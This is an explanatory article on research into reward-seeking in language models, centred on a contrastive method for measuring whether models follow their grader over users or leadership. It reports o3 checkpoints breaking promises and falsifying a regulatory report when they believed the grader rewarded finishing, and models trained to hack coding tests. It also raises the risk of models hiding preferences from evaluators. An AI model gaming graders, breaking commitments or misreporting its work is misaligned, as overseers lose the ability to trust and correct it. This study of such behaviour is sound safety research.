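| No reward training | 2% | 25% |
| Reward training | 30% | 80% |

Reward training alone raises the rate by 28 percentage points, and mentioning tests in the prompt alone raises it by 23. Together they raise it by 78 points, 27 more than the sum of their separate effects. The extra increase might occur because mentioning tests makes the task resemble those on which such sentences earned reward.

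The share of the 78-point rise that we attribute to reward training therefore depends on which factor we count first. It is 36 percent if we count reward training first and 71 percent if we count the mention first. Averaging these figures gives 53 percent, but that is only a convention for dividing an effect that reward training and the mention produced together.

Whether reward training and a mention of tests in the prompt strengthen each other depends on the scale. Reward training has a larger effect in percentage points when the prompt mentions tests, but a smaller effect on the odds. It multiplies the odds of the sentence by 21 without the mention and by 12 with it.

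A joint effect is also more sensitive to chance than the individual rates are. With 300 attempts in each cell, sampling error alone would give the 27-point estimate a range of about 18 to 36 points. Repeating the training could move the result further.

Khursheed and colleagues ran part of a design like this, with character training in place of the prompt. They gave hackable coding tasks to GPT-OSS 20b and to two versions of it that had already learned sets of rules. They rewarded only hacks in some runs and added reinforcement learning on the rules in others, and they repeated some of the training runs. Learning the rules did not prevent the models from learning to hack. A full experiment on stated goals would vary the prompt, the text and the reward independently, which takes at least eight combinations.

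### Opposite beliefs about the grader

These methods can show that reward made a sentence or an action more common, but not whether the model is trying to please its grader. A reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about the grader. They published a short account and a full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, in July 2026.

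The researchers began with coding style choices that have no right answer. For example, a Python programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a list comprehension or with an ordinary loop. Suppose the researchers finetune one copy of a model on invented documents in which OpenAI's code grader rewards comprehensions, and another on documents in which it rewards loops. If the first copy then writes more comprehensions than the second, its belief about the grader seems to have influenced its code.

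That result would be ambiguous, however, because a model that wants to please its users might reason that users probably like whatever graders reward. The team saw this kind of reasoning in early experiments. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that EU law favoured comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must want to comply with EU law, and it wrote comprehensions. Behaviour shifted by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents named, so the test could not identify which authority the model was trying to please.

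The team solved this by giving the grader a rival with the opposite preference. One copy learns that the grader $G$ prefers feature $f$ and the rival $D$ prefers its opposite, $\neg f$. The other copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is the share of programs with feature $f$, the grader gap is

$$\text{Grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. A model whose goal is to please its users now has no reason to write comprehensions for them, because it has learned that they prefer loops.

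A gap in percentage points has little room to grow if nearly all or nearly none of the programs have the feature. For most comparisons, the team therefore used the difference in log-odds:

$$\Delta_f = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

Here $R_1$ is the first share in the formula for the grader gap and $R_2$ is the second.

A simplified model helps to explain what this measures. Let $a$ be the log-odds that the model uses the feature after reading so many documents about it. Let $g$ be the push from the grader's preference and $d$ the push from the rival's. The two copies then have log-odds of $a+g-d$ and $a-g+d$, so

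$$\Delta_f = 2(g-d)$$

The term $a$ cancels, so the gap doesn't change if the documents make comprehensions more familiar in general. But the gap measures only how much more influence the grader has than the rival. It would be zero if neither influenced the model, or if both influenced it equally.

The team used documents instead of a prompt because many of the claims were implausible, such as OpenAI's executives insisting on for-loops. A capable model might disbelieve such a claim in a prompt or recognise it as a test. The documents described only what each authority wanted, because if they had shown AI models adopting a style, the finetuned model could have copied those models without caring about any grader. Each side of a conflict had about 4,600 documents, or ten million tokens, and the team matched the two sides in length and variety.

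### The gap during o3's training

The team applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capability training, before any safety training. The authorities were the grader, users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. EU law served as a control because it has little relevance to a coding model. The team finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every combination of six pairs of authorities, three style choices and two directions of belief. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of these included a temptation to misbehave, such as an opportunity to disable a monitor, but the team measured only the style of the code.

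The average gap in the grader's favour over each of its three rivals (users, leadership and EU law) grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The team estimated the probability of an increase at 1.000, rounded to three decimals, for each rival. The gaps between the rivals themselves stayed flat or changed comparatively little.

The gap between the grader and each of three rivals grew, while the rivals hardly moved relative to one another. The simpler explanation is that the grader gained influence. If its influence had stayed the same, all three rivals would have had to lose about the same amount.

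A late checkpoint might also show larger gaps because it absorbed the documents better. The comparisons without the grader can't rule this out. In the simplified model, better absorption would multiply both $g$ and $d$, which would enlarge a gap that was already positive and keep a near-zero gap near zero. This is close to the observed pattern. The team examined this possibility separately, along with longer reasoning and several others, and judged that none adequately explained the rise.

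The rise also varied by task. It was clear on short Python tasks and on a task involving a promise, where the probability of an increase was at least 0.99 against every rival. It was smaller and less certain on tasks with ethical dilemmas and on longer programming exercises. The team did not know why, but suggested that the models might recall the documents less often on those tasks. All the evidence about growth comes from a single training run.

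### Broken promises and false reports

The team then replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks at any cost and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other set, the grader and the leadership swapped preferences. In the first test, a model needed a supervisor's permission to finish a programming task, and had to promise never to use the file-editing tool that the task required. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model made the promise and then used the tool.

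| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 attempts, so the sampling error is only about 3 to 6 points either way. The gap grew from about 0.75 to 4.2 in log-odds.

The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it read any of the documents, so they did not make it dishonest. It became far more honest only when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often than it originally had in both conditions. The team suspects that reading so much text about honesty made both checkpoints more honest in general, an effect that cancels out when we compare the two beliefs.

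A simple drive to complete tasks doesn't fit the late checkpoint's results, because an agent with that drive should have kept breaking its promise whatever the grader rewarded. Obedience to OpenAI's leadership doesn't fit either, since the checkpoint usually did the opposite of what it had learned the leadership wanted. In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report. The gap between the two beliefs was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

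In one trace that the team selected, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regarded a broken commitment as a failure, then wrote, "Would grader mark that as a pass?" It reasoned that the unit tests would fail, wrote that "we want to complete the task", and decided to make the promise and break it. The rest of the trace connects the remark about completing the task to a belief about the grader, though someone who read only that remark might attribute it to the prompt or to a task-completion drive. The difference between the two copies is evidence that beliefs about the grader affected what the model did.

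### Testing the method on known cases

To check that the gap identifies the authority that a model tries to please, the team made three versions of GPT-OSS 120b with known loyalties, one each to the grader, the users and the leadership. For each version, they told the model to act for that authority and kept the attempts in which it did so. They then rewrote the reasoning so that pleasing the authority appeared to be the model's own aim, and finetuned the model on the rewritten attempts. When asked directly whom it worked for, the grader's version named the grader on 99 percent of questions, the leadership's version named the leadership on 94 percent, and the users' version named the users on 82 percent.

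On short Python tasks, the gaps always favoured the authority that each version had learned to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader instead. The team attributes this to weak training, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and finetuning moved it towards users on all four sets.

A grader gap shows that a model has a disposition, but not where the disposition came from. The grader's version had a large gap and stated that it worked for the grader, but it had learned both by imitating text, with no reward for its own attempts. To find out whether reward produced the disposition, researchers have to measure the gap before and after reward training, as the team did with o3.

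They made a similar comparison with two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack coding tasks. The figures below are the average gaps between comprehensions and all three alternatives on short Python tasks.

| Model | Before hacking training | After hacking training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The measurement agrees with Redwood Research's independent impression that GPT-OSS became reward-seeking faster than Kimi. Kimi's result is much weaker evidence. Its gap against users rose only from 0 to 7 points, and each rate came from a single finetuned copy. When the team repeated one finetuning five times on a smaller model, the rates varied by 4 to 6 points, even though any two runs shared more than 80 percent of their documents. The documents were about OpenAI, which Kimi has no particular reason to obey. The gap could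 also be small because the documents failed to influence the model, so Kimi may be more reward-seeking than its figures suggest.

### What the gap of 33 points means

The unmodified GPT-OSS already had a gap of 33 points. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning before release, so some of the gap may be reward-seeking that the model learned then. But the figure could also come from the documents, because a grader that rewards a coding style is more plausible than a company leadership that imposes one. After finetuning, the model recalled the grader's preference in at least 93 percent of answers, while its recall for other authorities was sometimes as low as 78 percent.

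A model that cares about good code could favour the grader too. In one sample document, graders treat comprehensions as a sign of Python expertise, and a model might take that as advice about quality. GPT-OSS may also rank anything belonging to OpenAI above its users. In earlier attempts at the users' version, it reasoned that OpenAI's policies came first, although this wouldn't explain why it favoured the grader over OpenAI's own leadership.

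The rise from 33 to 86 is easier to interpret because the team used the same documents before and after the hacking training, so any advantage the documents gave the grader should have been present both times. Measuring how much of the original 33 came from reward would require a copy of GPT-OSS from before OpenAI's reinforcement learning.

### A toolkit of hacks and a large gap

Redwood Research's two models may be the ones that Yudelson and Ivanov described as having a toolkit of hacks and no general drive for reward. Both pairs started from GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 and learned to cheat on coding tasks through reinforcement learning. In each pair, the GPT-OSS model learned this more thoroughly than the Kimi model. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research supervised Yudelson and Ivanov, who thank Aghyad Deeb, the person who answered Højmark and colleagues' questions about the Redwood models.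 Neither team says that the models are the same, and even if they came from the same runs, they could be different checkpoints.

If they are the same, the two teams interpret them differently. Højmark and colleagues' documents never mentioned the hacks the models had learned, so the team took the larger gap as a sign of a broad tendency to satisfy graders. A set of tricks for passing tests would not include a rule to use whichever quotation marks the grader likes.

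The evidence for the toolkit reading came from tasks in which a model had to discover how to get reward. In Deeb's number-guessing task, for example, both of Yudelson and Ivanov's models took the best-rewarded action once they found it, but they rarely explored enough to do so. Højmark and colleagues' documents, by contrast, told the models exactly what the grader wanted, and complying took no effort. A model could readily please a grader whose wishes it knew and still make little effort to learn what an unfamiliar grader wanted.

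The larger gap therefore counts against the view that these models learned only a set of tricks, provided they are the same models. It doesn't establish a drive that operates everywhere, because all the measurements and nearly all the training involved writing code. A better test would be to teach the models opposite beliefs about a grader of essays or travel plans. If hacking training also increased the gap there, tricks for software tasks would be unlikely to explain it.

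### Why a model might follow its grader

A large gap does not show why the model sides with the grader. The model may seek reward as an end or as a means to another goal. It may also regard the grader as the proper judge of its work, as an employee might follow a written inspection standard over a manager's remarks.

The reason affects what happens when developers try to correct the model. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list of research questions from the same project, asks whether reward-seeking models are harder to align. It argues that the strongest argument that they are involves a model that pleases its overseers now to accomplish something else later.

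The contrastive method might help separate these motives if researchers varied a different belief. They could use documents to teach one copy of a model that its scores determine how developers will change it, and another copy that nobody will use the scores. A model that wanted approval for its own sake should follow the grader in both cases, while a model protecting another goal should have less reason to do so in the second. The test would work only if the models believed the documents, and Højmark and colleagues are unsure how long models will keep doing so. They warn that a more capable model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs and hide the preferences the test was meant to reveal.
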